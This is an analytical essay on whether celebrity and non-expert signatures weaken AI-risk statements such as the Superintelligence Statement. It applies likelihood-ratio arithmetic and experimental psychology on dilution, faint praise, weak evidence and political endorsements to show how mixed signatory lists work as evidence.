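Suppose three experts sign a statement, and each had a 30% chance of signing if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. If they decided independently, their combined ratio is 27, which raises a reader's confidence in the statement from 20% to 87%.

Twenty celebrities then sign. They know nothing about AI, and each has a 40% chance of signing whether or not the statement is true. The probability of seeing all 23 names is 0.3³ × 0.4²⁰ if the statement is true and 0.1³ × 0.4²⁰ if it is false. The factor 0.4²⁰ appears in both, so it cancels, and the ratio is still 27.

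What falls is the average ratio per name, from 3 to 29/23, or about 1.26. Someone who judged the list by its average would think that the celebrities had ruined it, although the reader still ends at 87%. The table adds a list with 100 celebrities and one with 20 slightly informed people, each with a ratio of 1.1:

| Signatories | Average ratio per name | Combined ratio | Reader's probability afterwards |
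|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 3 | 27 | 87% |
| Three experts, 20 celebrities | 1.26 | 27 | 87% |
| Three experts, 100 celebrities | 1.06 | 27 | 87% |
| Three experts, 20 slightly informed people | 1.35 | about 182 | 98% |

In the last row, the average has fallen by more than half, but the evidence has become almost seven times as strong. This illustrates Peirce's point about thin fibres. The true gain would be smaller, because 20 real people would rarely be fully independent.

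Weak respondents can spoil a survey that reports only an average. If three experts put the chance of extinction at 10% and 20 celebrities put it at 50%, the mean is about 45%, and anyone who sees only the mean learns little about what the experts think. A signatory list doesn't combine its names into a single number, so a reader can still pick out the experts.

Few celebrity signatures have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the Superintelligence Statement, is married to Tasha McCauley, a former member of OpenAI's board, so he may have heard more about AI companies than most actors. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* quotes the comment he added to his signature. But the comment is mostly about AI that grooms children, turns people into "slop junkies" and makes money from advertising, so it helps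 explain why he signed but gives readers little reason to revise their estimate of the chance of extinction.

### When extra names do harm

The proof assumes that the celebrities' signatures have a likelihood ratio of 1 given everything else the reader knows, and that adding them changes neither the text nor the experts' signatures. If either assumption fails, weaker signatories can cause evidential dilution, a real fall in the support the list gives its claim.

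An extra signatory lowers the total directly if he is more likely to endorse the claim when it is false than when it is true. One signatory with a ratio of 0.5 would reduce the total from 27 to 13.5 and leave the reader at 77%. A bad record isn't enough to give someone a ratio below 1, so a reader who thinks Bannon is wrong about nearly everything would need some further reason to give him one. If someone hears 100 claims, 90 of them false, and endorses half of the true ones and half of the false ones, then 45 of the 50 claims he endorses are false. His endorsement still has a ratio of 1, because he is equally likely to endorse a true claim or a false one. Ratios below 1 arise in more unusual cases. For example, a celebrity who is paid to promote investments could have one if sound investments find buyers without him, because he would then be more likely to promote bad ones.

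Bannon's name may even strengthen the evidence slightly. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, signed the same statement, and few people would have predicted that the two would agree. A reader who suspected the experts of signing for partisan reasons now has less reason to, and can give their signatures a little more weight.

Forged names weaken the evidence differently, by making the genuine signatures less trustworthy. The false signatures on the Pause letter showed that nobody was checking names properly. Suppose that, if an expert hadn't signed, there was a 10% chance that someone would add the expert's name anyway, whether or not the claim was true. The name would then appear 37% of the time if the claim is true and 19% if it is false, a ratio of about 1.9 instead of 3. Three such names have a combined ratio of about 7.4, which leaves the reader at 65%. A forged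 signature raises the same doubt whether the name belongs to a Turing laureate or a musician. The doubt matters little for someone like Hinton, whose views readers can confirm elsewhere.

Organisers may also weaken the text to attract more people. In the earlier example of experts' private estimates, a signature had a ratio of 3 on the statement that the risk is at least 10%, but only 1.4 on the milder statement that the risk deserves attention. If three of ten experts signed the stronger text, their signatures would have a combined ratio of 27. If seven signed the milder text, the combined ratio would be only about 10.5. Including the experts who declined, the ratios are about 4.6 for the stronger text and 2.3 for the milder one, so the milder text provides about half as much evidence despite having more than twice as many signatures.

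Here too, the damage doesn't depend on who the extra signatories are. The cautious wording of *Pacing the Frontier* attracted employees of AI companies, many of whom know a great deal about AI. Zvi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the letter might one day restrain, have both endorsed it.

Finally, a headline count can hide which signatories are experts. Someone who hears only that 23 people signed, and guesses that one was an expert, would use a ratio of 3 instead of 27. Someone who assumes all 23 were experts would raise 3 to the 23rd power and get about 94 billion. When weaker signatories are included, readers who see only the total can therefore underestimate or overestimate the evidence, and they need a list of names and occupations to correct the error.

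If a reader recognises 20 names out of 700, those 20 are a poor guide to the rest because they aren't a random sample. People are much more likely to recognise an actor than a professor of machine learning, so a reader could easily know all the celebrities and none of the experts. Looking up ten unfamiliar names at random would be much more informative.

### Celebrities as a sign of missing experts

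The best argument against weaker names is that they suggest the organisers couldn't get stronger ones. Suppose experts are less willing to endorse a false claim, so organisers have a 30% chance of running short of experts if the claim is true and a 70% chance if it is false. A shortage then has a likelihood ratio of 30/70, or about 0.43. If it is independent of the three expert signatures, given whether the claim is true, it reduces their combined ratio from 27 to about 11.6, and the reader ends up 74% confident in the claim instead of 87%.

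The celebrities' signatures don't make the experts any less reliable, but they are evidence about who isn't on the list. The psychologists Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013) analyse a similar puzzle in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, in which a weak compliment makes people think worse of somebody. If a maths teacher's reference for a student mentions only that he is polite and punctual, a university will probably conclude that he is bad at maths, even though both are good qualities. Harris and colleagues explain this as an inference from missing evidence, since the teacher would surely have praised the student's maths if it were any good.

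In their model, a source can assert the important claim, deny it, or say nothing about it. Silence counts against the claim when it is less likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the teacher would leave out maths ability 20% of the time if the student were good at maths and 60% of the time if he were not. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, and a reader who gave the student a 50% chance of being good at maths drops to 25%. A tutor who hardly knows the student might leave it out 90% of the time in either case, so the tutor's silence would not change the reader's estimate.

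The same psychologists had already tested this in *Damned by Faint Praise* (2009). They gave 95 students at Cardiff University a fictional application from James Driver to study mathematics, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 whether he should get a place. Some then read a comment saying that James was punctual and tried to look smart. It came either from the maths teacher who had taught him throughout his A-level or from a tutor who saw him once a term. Others read the teacher's comment after a paragraph in which the same teacher praised his mathematical ability.

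The teacher's comment lowered the ratings when it stood alone and raised them when it followed the praise. The same comment from the tutor had no reliable effect. The students also estimated how likely the teacher or tutor was to mention James's ability, and the changes the model predicted from these estimates correlated at 0.43 with the students' actual ratings. This is decent support for the model, although the estimates were about whether James was a good mathematician and the ratings were about whether he should get a place. The result for the tutor is also less clear than it looks, because nearly all the students who saw only the weak comment, including those who read it from the tutor, gave estimates that implied some drop.

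A warning about AI signed only by actors and musicians would resemble the teacher's faint praise. Its organisers would have had good reason to include an AI researcher, so readers could fairly infer that they had failed to find one. The Superintelligence Statement, whose signatories include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, is closer to the letter that praised James's maths before mentioning his punctuality. Readers would learn almost nothing from the absence of Turing Award winners on a local club's petition about AI, because nobody would expect the club to know any.

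The comparison is imperfect because nothing important is missing once the teacher has praised James's maths, whereas a list with three experts may still be short of the thirty a reader expected. How much the shortage counts depends on how complete the record should be, which Harris and colleagues call epistemic closure. A passenger who doesn't find Oxford on a railway timetable can be confident that the train won't stop there, because the timetable lists every stop, but no list of signatories is that complete.

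Readers also need to avoid counting the same refusals twice. If they know that the organisers asked 100 experts and three signed, they can calculate the effect of the 97 refusals directly. The celebrities' signatures then add no information about a shortage of willing experts.

### Organisers who wanted variety

The fall from 27 to 11.6 assumes that the celebrities prove there was a shortage. Usually they only hint at one, and the strength of the hint depends on whether the organisers would have invited them anyway. The table keeps the 30% and 70% chances of a shortage and varies what the organisers would do:

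| Chance of adding celebrities if experts are short | Chance if they are not | Ratio for the celebrities | Combined ratio | Reader's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.43 | 11.6 | 74% |
| 90% | 30% | 0.67 | 18 | 82% |
| 90% | 60% | 0.85 | 23 | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 27 | 87% |

In the bottom row, the organisers want celebrities however many experts they have, so the celebrities' names carry no information about a shortage.

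The Future of Life Institute was probably close to the bottom row when it organised the Superintelligence Statement. Castanet reports that the institute included Bannon and Beck to appeal to President Trump's political movement, at a time when the White House was trying to loosen limits on AI. Adding more professors could not have given the statement that appeal. The institute also seems to have been trying to reach very different audiences with its other signatories, who include a former president of Ireland, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and the musician will.i.am.

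The institute had another reason to want non-experts to sign, because one of the statement's conditions for lifting the prohibition is "strong public buy-in". Actors and politicians can't say much about whether superintelligence is safe, but opposition from so many different kinds of people is at least some evidence that this condition hasn't been met. A signatory who adds little evidence about the size of the danger can therefore still add evidence on another question the statement raises.

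The Center for AI Safety also wanted some variety among signatories. It hoped to make concern among "experts and public figures" common knowledge, so the presence of public figures is poor evidence that the scientists refused to sign.

An organiser who says they want a variety of signatories may still be short of experts. Weaker signatories suggest a shortage much more strongly when they stand in for experts than when they have a role of their own. The Oregon Petition counted people with a bachelor's degree in any science towards its total of more than 30,000 scientists, so they were standing in for the climate specialists a reader would expect. Prince Harry has a separate role, since nobody presents him as a computer scientist.

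### Attacks on the weakest supporter

A long list also gives critics more people to attack. In *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014), Scott Alexander describes the "weak man". Unlike a straw man, which nobody really argues, a weak man is a terrible argument that a few unrepresentative people do make, and that an opponent brings up because it is easy to defeat. His example is an atheist who attacks religion by describing, perhaps accurately, the Westboro Baptist Church, a tiny group that pickets funerals.

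Alexander thinks such attacks work by changing which example comes to mind first. Someone who thinks of the Dalai Lama when they hear "religion" will judge it differently from someone who thinks of an inquisitor. He also describes an inoculation effect, in which people who have seen a bad argument for an idea refuted are more likely to doubt the idea later, even when they hear a better argument. A critic who keeps talking about Harry and Bannon could affect how people judge AI risk in the same ways without saying anything false. Experiments could test whether readers of signatory lists respond this way.

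The attack does little to weaken the evidence. If a critic shows that a celebrity knows nothing about AI, the celebrity's ratio is 1, and a reader who had already set it at 1 has no reason to change it. The critic could lower the combined ratio of 27 in the earlier example only by giving reasons to discount the three experts.

Critics can also nearly always find a weak name. If each signatory has a 2% chance of being embarrassing, a list of 30 has about a 45% chance of including at least one who is, and a list of 700 is practically certain to. This holds whether or not the claim is true, so finding an embarrassing signatory is almost worthless as evidence about the claim.

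Philip Ball's Prospect essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, could have become an attack of this kind. It begins by suggesting that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger might be "mere foot soldiers" in the effort to build powerful AI. But in the same sentence Ball admits that nobody could say this of Hinton, and his main objection to how the industry frames the debate would apply to Hinton too. A critic can reasonably start with the least impressive person on the other side if they then address the most impressive one.

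Other reactions to Coxon's resignation seem to have been less careful. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes long Twitter threads that claimed to expose former employees, organisations and public figures who warn about AI, and accused them of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston blames much of this on industry insiders and political groups with their own motives. He sides with the people under attack, but grants that well-funded groups are also trying to publicise the risks and deserve scepticism. His argument has the same limit as the one he criticises. If industry money is behind the threads, readers have a reason to check the allegations, but the allegations could still be true.

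Zvi, who also supports AI safety, says these personal attacks mainly target effective altruism. Some criticism of that movement does bear on the evidence. If a critic showed that one funder or one circle of friends lay behind 50 signatures, those signatures would be less independent and the list would be weaker evidence. This would do more damage than finding one signatory with silly opinions, because it would affect many signatures at once.

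Alexander also warns against the opposite mistake of treating every complaint about an unrepresentative person as a trick. If members of the Westboro church throw bricks through someone's window, the victim can fairly complain about them without first praising other believers. Similarly, people who object to an AI executive signing a warning may be worried about what the executive is building, not trying to discredit Hinton, and Hinton's defenders don't have to defend the executive.

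### The CAIS bar for names

The organisers of the CAIS statement published only signatories above a certain bar, partly to give the list greater authority. Leaving out the people below it made no difference to the evidence if they had a ratio of 1, but lost some weak evidence if their ratio was slightly above 1. In the earlier table, 20 such people multiplied the odds by almost seven, though real signatories who had read the same articles and followed the same experts would have added much less.

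The bar did have practical advantages. The organisers had fewer identities to check, so they were less likely to publish a forgery. The total was also less misleading, because a news report that hundreds of notable people have signed is fairly accurate. And critics had fewer signatories they could easily attack.

But none of this required leaving people out. CAIS already sorted its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and could have added a third group for everyone else whose identity it had confirmed. Readers could then have looked only at the experts in the first group, or also seen how many less prominent researchers had signed.

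The second label suggests that the bar was at least partly about prominence, which is a poor substitute for knowledge. A little-known doctoral student who tests every day whether AI models deceive people might have a ratio of 2, while a famous investor might have a ratio of 1. A bar based on prominence would keep the investor and exclude the student, even though three such students who had reached their views independently would have multiplied the odds by 8.

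## How readers respond to mixed lists

A celebrity signature with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the evidence in a list unchanged, but few readers weigh signatures this way. Psychologists have known since the early 1980s that irrelevant information can make people respond less to relevant information, which they call the dilution effect. If it extends to signatory lists, Prince Harry's name could make Geoffrey Hinton's less persuasive, even though it doesn't weaken Hinton's signature as evidence.

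### Study hours and tennis

In the best-known demonstration, published in 1981, Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Robert Lemley asked people to predict a student's grades. People told only that he studied 3 hours a week confidently predicted low grades, and those told 31 hours confidently predicted high ones. When the description also mentioned something irrelevant, such as how many plants he kept, the predictions moved towards the middle, sometimes by a lot.

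Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, repeated the experiment with 160 undergraduates. Some read only how many hours a student called Robert studied, while others also read that he was cheerful or played tennis a few times a month. Those given the extra details made less extreme predictions about his grades. Details that suggested an ordinary student would have been a good reason to predict ordinary grades, so the researchers used only details that at least 80% of a separate group had rated as worthless for predicting grades. Most people in another group also denied that the details pointed to an average student.

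Irrelevant details affected students who expected to have to justify their predictions more than they affected the other students. These students also responded more strongly to extra facts that did matter, such as whether Robert enjoyed his courses. Expecting to justify their predictions led them to use more information, but they got no better at telling which of it was useful. So a journalist or civil servant who has to defend an opinion of a signatory list may be more distracted by the celebrities than someone who only glances at it.

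Nisbett and his colleagues thought people were judging by resemblance. A student who barely studies closely resembles most people's idea of a student who fails, but one who also plays tennis and keeps plants resembles it less. Peters and Rothbart support a version of this explanation in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*. In two experiments, they found that the effect depended on how typical of the category the irrelevant details were, and that some details could reverse it.

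If lists work the same way, an economist who knows nothing about AI would weaken a list's persuasiveness less than an equally uninformed musician, because economists look more like people who sign scientific warnings. The economist might even make the list more persuasive. Padding a list with professors from unrelated fields could then mislead readers more than padding it with actors, whom readers can easily discount.

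Dilution can also make people's judgments more accurate. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* describes an experiment with simple visual stimuli in which people estimated likelihood ratios, so the researchers could compare each answer with the correct one. People judged the mixture of relevant and irrelevant evidence accurately, but they overestimated the relevant evidence when they saw it alone. Suppose three experts' signatures have a combined likelihood ratio of 27, but a reader who starts at 20% confidence treats it as 100 and moves to 96%. If adding some celebrities brings the reader's estimate of the ratio down to 27, their confidence falls to the correct 87%. An experiment that measured only this fall would wrongly suggest that the celebrities had made the reader's judgment worse.

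### A free song and a cheaper iPod

Organisers add names because they expect each one to help. *The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) tested whether people who put packages together are right to expect this. In one of its seven studies, 42 people recruited online said how much they would pay for an iPod Touch as a gift. Those who saw the iPod with a cover offered $242 on average, but those who saw it with a cover and a free music download offered only $177. Another 12 people imagined that they were in charge of the packages and wanted customers to think them valuable, and 11 of them included the download.

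The sample was small, and the results are compatible with a true difference anywhere from under $5 to over $120. But Weaver and colleagues found similar patterns in their other studies, including one on hotel advertisements. They think presenters consider each item separately and add up the benefits, while an audience forms one impression of the whole, much as adding warm water to hot water cools it. Presenters predicted the audience's judgment better when the researchers prompted them to think about the "big picture".

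An organiser choosing signatories is in the presenter's position, and could easily say yes to will.i.am when asking whether each candidate would help. Comparing drafts with and without a name may not show whether it weakens the list, because most readers see only the published version. In Weaver and Garcia's *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, people averaged when they judged one bundle alone but added when they saw two side by side. A job at a little-known credit union can therefore weaken a Goldman Sachs banker's CV read alone, but strengthen it when compared with a CV that lists only Goldman Sachs.

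Experiments on persuasion are more relevant to AI warnings than research on gift packages. *The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) reports four persuasion experiments, and the first two gave opposite results. In one, a fictitious politician argued for renovating a cultural centre. His strong argument was that new heating and insulation would cut pollution, and his weak ones included better lighting in the foyer. Support on a five-point scale averaged 3.88 among people who read only the strong argument and 4.22 among those who also read three weak ones. In the other, which concerned a railway line, support averaged 3.75 with the strong argument alone and 3.47 with three weak ones added.

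The researchers suggest that the cultural centre's weak arguments weren't weak enough, since readers had rated them closer to the strong one. A later experiment on health checks supports this, because adding moderately strong arguments to a strong one made the case more persuasive, while adding weak arguments made it less persuasive. By analogy, the signature of a competent but little-known computer scientist should make a list more persuasive, even if an actor's signature makes it less so.

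The weak arguments in the railway experiment also reduced support much less than simple averaging would predict. People who read only the three weak arguments rated the project 2.70. If readers had given all four arguments equal weight, support would have fallen from 3.75 to about 2.96. It fell only to 3.47, which implies that the three weak arguments together got about a quarter of the weight. Readers who weighed signatories similarly would still give Hinton most of the weight.

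### A weak reason can be worse than none

Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, psychologists at Brown University, found that weak support for a claim can make it seem less likely, even when there is no strong support to dilute. In an example from Brown University (2011), some people read that widespread use of hybrid and electric cars could reduce carbon emissions, then estimated the chance that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Others first read that a bill passed by the Senate would give buyers a $250 tax credit. They gave lower estimates, although people who saw the tax credit by itself considered it a reason to expect more such cars.

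*The "Weak Evidence Effect"* (Scharfenberg, 2011) describes one of the experiments, which used an endorsement as the weak evidence. About a month before the 2010 US midterm elections, 98 people took part. Some read only that elections for the House of Representatives were coming up. Others also read that the Denver Post had endorsed Ryan Frazier, a Republican in a close race in Colorado. The endorsement was good news for Republicans but gave readers little basis for a prediction.

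Fernbach told Good Morning America that people focus on the weak evidence they have just read and are less likely to consider other facts. Someone thinking about a $250 tax credit, for example, may forget about petrol prices and better batteries. He also said that participants in all five experiments had to decide quickly. According to Medical Xpress' *No news is better news* (2011), Sloman thought people could weigh evidence well if they had enough incentive, though he added, "you'd be surprised". There is reason to doubt this, because giving Tetlock and Boettger's students an incentive to be careful made dilution worse.

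Sloman also suggested that people might undermine an opposing position by emphasising its weakest argument. This somewhat supports Scott Alexander's suspicion that attacks on a "weak man" work by changing what comes to mind, although the Brown experiments didn't test attacks.

A commenter on the forum post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* objects that the participants may have been rational, because people should consider why a speaker chose a piece of evidence as well as the evidence itself. If a $250 tax credit is the best evidence a supporter of electric cars can offer, electric cars probably have poor prospects.

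Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (2022), tested this idea with a game. A judge estimates how likely it is that five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, average more than 5 inches. A contestant who wants the judge to say "longer" sees all five sticks and shows the judge one.

Suppose a contestant shows a 6-inch stick. If every whole number of inches is equally likely, the chance that the sticks average more than 5 inches is about 47% before any are shown. A 6-inch stick picked at random would raise it to 54%. But a contestant who wants to win will show the longest stick, and if that is only 6 inches, the chance is under 3%. So the same stick can be weak evidence that the average is above 5 inches or very strong evidence against it, depending on how the contestant chose it.

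The researchers asked 723 people which stick a contestant would show, and then had them play the judge. About two-thirds expected the strongest available stick. When these people saw a weak one, their belief in the contestant's side averaged about 35 on a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. That shift was in the right direction but much smaller than the arithmetic justifies if contestants always show their best stick. Among the other participants, weak evidence did not reliably lower belief in the side it supported.

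This resembles the faint praise for James the maths applicant, so a celebrity at the top of a list should also backfire mainly with readers who expect the organisers to put their strongest signatories first.

### Why a stated fact seems relevant

A similar explanation might cover the dilution effect itself. In ordinary conversation, people mention things because they matter, so someone who reads that Robert plays tennis may reasonably assume the researchers had a reason for saying so. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, gave people good or bad information about a product along with irrelevant facts. These facts weakened people's reactions, but not when the researchers called their relevance into question.

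This finding is disputed. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed the data and found "only weak, if any, support" for the conversational explanation. Igou and Bless defended their work in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007), arguing that Kemmelmeier's alternative, based on people's motives, also had limits. *The dilution effect*, a study using witness testimony, was designed to minimise conversational cues and still found dilution. Such cues are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but they may add to it when someone has visibly chosen what to include.

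Readers can fairly ask why Prince Harry is on a list about superintelligence, and if the page doesn't answer, some will assume his opinion on the technology is supposed to count. If Igou and Bless are right, a sentence explaining that he signed as a public figure might reduce the dilution.

### Nature's endorsement of Joe Biden

Many readers distrust some of the people on a mixed list. An experiment in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* found that testimony from a reliable source increased people's belief in a claim, while the same testimony from an unreliable source reduced it. A source's poor record alone doesn't justify believing a claim less, but if readers react this way, Steve Bannon's signature could make some of them less likely to believe the statement.

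An endorsement can also damage the endorser. In October 2020, the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Zhang ran an online experiment with 4,260 Americans, reported in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). Half read about the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang compared the two groups among the 3,885 people who had expressed a preference for Biden or Donald Trump.

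Among Trump supporters, the endorsement reduced trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63, both large effects. When Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus, about 23% of the Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for one from *Nature*, compared with 37% of those in the control group. Trump supporters' trust in US scientists in general also fell, by about 0.15 standard deviations. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly at most, and the endorsement showed little sign of changing anyone's opinion of either candidate.

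Trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who hadn't expected *Nature* to endorse anyone as among those who were sure it had. This suggests they were learning something about the journal, not just reacting to a reminder of politics.

*Nature* backed one side in an election, whereas the Superintelligence Statement has well-known supporters on both sides of American politics. An experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, which Zhang cites, may be a closer comparison. It found that scientists who argued for climate policies lost little or no credibility. If the same holds for AI, Hinton can call for a prohibition without much damage to his reputation. But neither experiment tested whether people think less of a scientist who signs the same text as Bannon.

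Zhang also showed participants a quotation saying that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. He reminded those in the endorsement group that *Nature* had backed Biden. Trump supporters in that group were not detectably less likely to believe in the consensus, or in human-caused climate change, than those in the control group. But the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a drop as large as the one in trust in scientists, so it doesn't show that distrust of a messenger affects belief in a percentage less than belief in an opinion. And because both groups saw the quotation, the comparison can't show whether the 97% figure persuaded anybody.

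None of these experiments showed people a signatory list. In the most direct test, researchers would show the Superintelligence Statement to three random groups, each with a different list of signatories: only the scientists, the same scientists mixed with Harry, Bannon and will.i.am, or all of those names under separate headings. Participants would then estimate how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe and, separately, how widely people support a prohibition.

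### The prince in the headline

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted its October 2025 statement to appeal to Trump's supporters, through Bannon and Glenn Beck, and to show that concern had spread beyond specialists. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Castanet that earlier arguments had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds", and that criticism had now "gone very mainstream".

Tegmark had written to the chief executives of all the major US AI developers without expecting them to sign. He felt sorry for them because he thought competition left each of them unable to stop alone. He planned to stigmatise the race to superintelligence until the government stepped in. Musicians and television hosts may be better at stigmatising something than computer scientists, so will.i.am was a sensible choice for this purpose. It probably helped that he has embraced AI in his own music, which makes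 him harder to dismiss as an enemy of the technology.

But the mix also affected what readers saw first. Castanet's headline named only Prince Harry and Meghan. Its opening sentence mentioned "prominent computer scientists" but named Bannon and Beck. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio appeared much further down, after quotations from Harry and Stuart Russell. AFP's headline put celebrities ahead of "AI giants".

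In terms of the game with the sticks, FLI had shown all its sticks, including some 9-inch ones, and the headline writer picked a 6-inch one. Editors lead with a prince because people click on princes, so his place in the headline is no evidence of a shortage of scientists. But a reader who saw only the headline and assumed that the organisers had chosen it might think they had no stronger signatories. The readers most likely to make this mistake don't read past the headline, so a well-organised page of signatories can't help them.

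Castanet's criticism was about hype, and it would have made just as much sense if only professors had signed. Castanet pointed out that the companies pursuing superintelligence sometimes exaggerate what their products can do. Mathematicians and AI scientists had recently ridiculed OpenAI after one of its researchers claimed that ChatGPT had solved open mathematical problems, when it had only found and summarised what was already online. Tegmark agreed that much was "overhyped" but said that AI had still progressed faster in four years than most people predicted.

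### The right witness for the claim

A mixed list makes more sense as evidence about politics. The table gives invented likelihood ratios for four of the statement's signatories and two different claims. A reader starts at 20% for each claim, and the signatories decide independently:

| Signatory | Superintelligence would be dangerous | Restrictions could win support from both parties |
|---|---|---|
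| Geoffrey Hinton | 3 | 1 |
| Steve Bannon | 1 | 3 |
| Susan Rice | 1 | 2 |
| will.i.am | 1 | 1.1 |
| All four combined | 3 | 6.6 |
| Reader's probability afterwards | 43% | 62% |

Hinton's signature provides all the evidence for the claim about danger but none for the claim about politics, for which Bannon's is the most useful. Bannon's signature is good evidence of what he is willing to argue for in public, but weaker evidence of what his audience thinks. A poll would measure public opinion better, but it wouldn't show that a prominent Trump ally was willing to support the cause.

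*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is better suited to showing political support because it puts organisations first. Its website describes it as a declaration "for keeping humans in charge of artificial intelligence" and displays the logos of 42 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. The list also includes the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, and two groups that agree on little else, the Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America.

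An organisation can do more for a political campaign than a celebrity can, since it may have staff, contacts in government and members to mobilise. SAG-AFTRA's endorsement is weak evidence that AI might escape human control, because actors have an obvious reason to fear software that can imitate them. But that fear also suggests the union will keep campaigning after press coverage declines. A church leader has no special knowledge of neural networks, but is a good person to ask whether churches would support restrictions.

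The 42 logos need the same caution as a count of individual names. Common Cause appears twice, once for the national organisation and once for its California branch. FLI, ControlAI and Pause AI already campaign on the dangers of AI, so their support was predictable. Support from the family institute and the teachers' union is stronger evidence because it is more surprising. But a union's endorsement shows what its leaders decided, and many of its members may never have heard of the declaration.

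Organisers who want to show expert judgment have good reason to list experts separately, as the Center for AI Safety did with its two categories. Weaver and colleagues provide some experimental support for this. People they prompted to consider items one at a time came closer to adding the items' values than averaging them. Separate headings might encourage readers to do the same, although a heading is a much weaker prompt than an experimenter's instructions.

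Separate headings work only if the experts know about the claim in question. In autumn 2026, at least 80 technology researchers, executives and academics signed a statement, known as the "misanthropic statement", that called Anthropic reckless shortly before its shares began trading. Tegmark signed, a year after organising the mixed list. According to The National, he accused Anthropic's leaders of warning publicly about AI that improves itself while privately telling prospective investors that their work on it is a "competitive advantage". Judea Pearl, who won a Turing Award for his work on reasoning under uncertainty, also signed. A prospective investor who had heard the pitch would be a better witness to what Anthropic said than Pearl, even though his name looks far more relevant than Prince Harry's.
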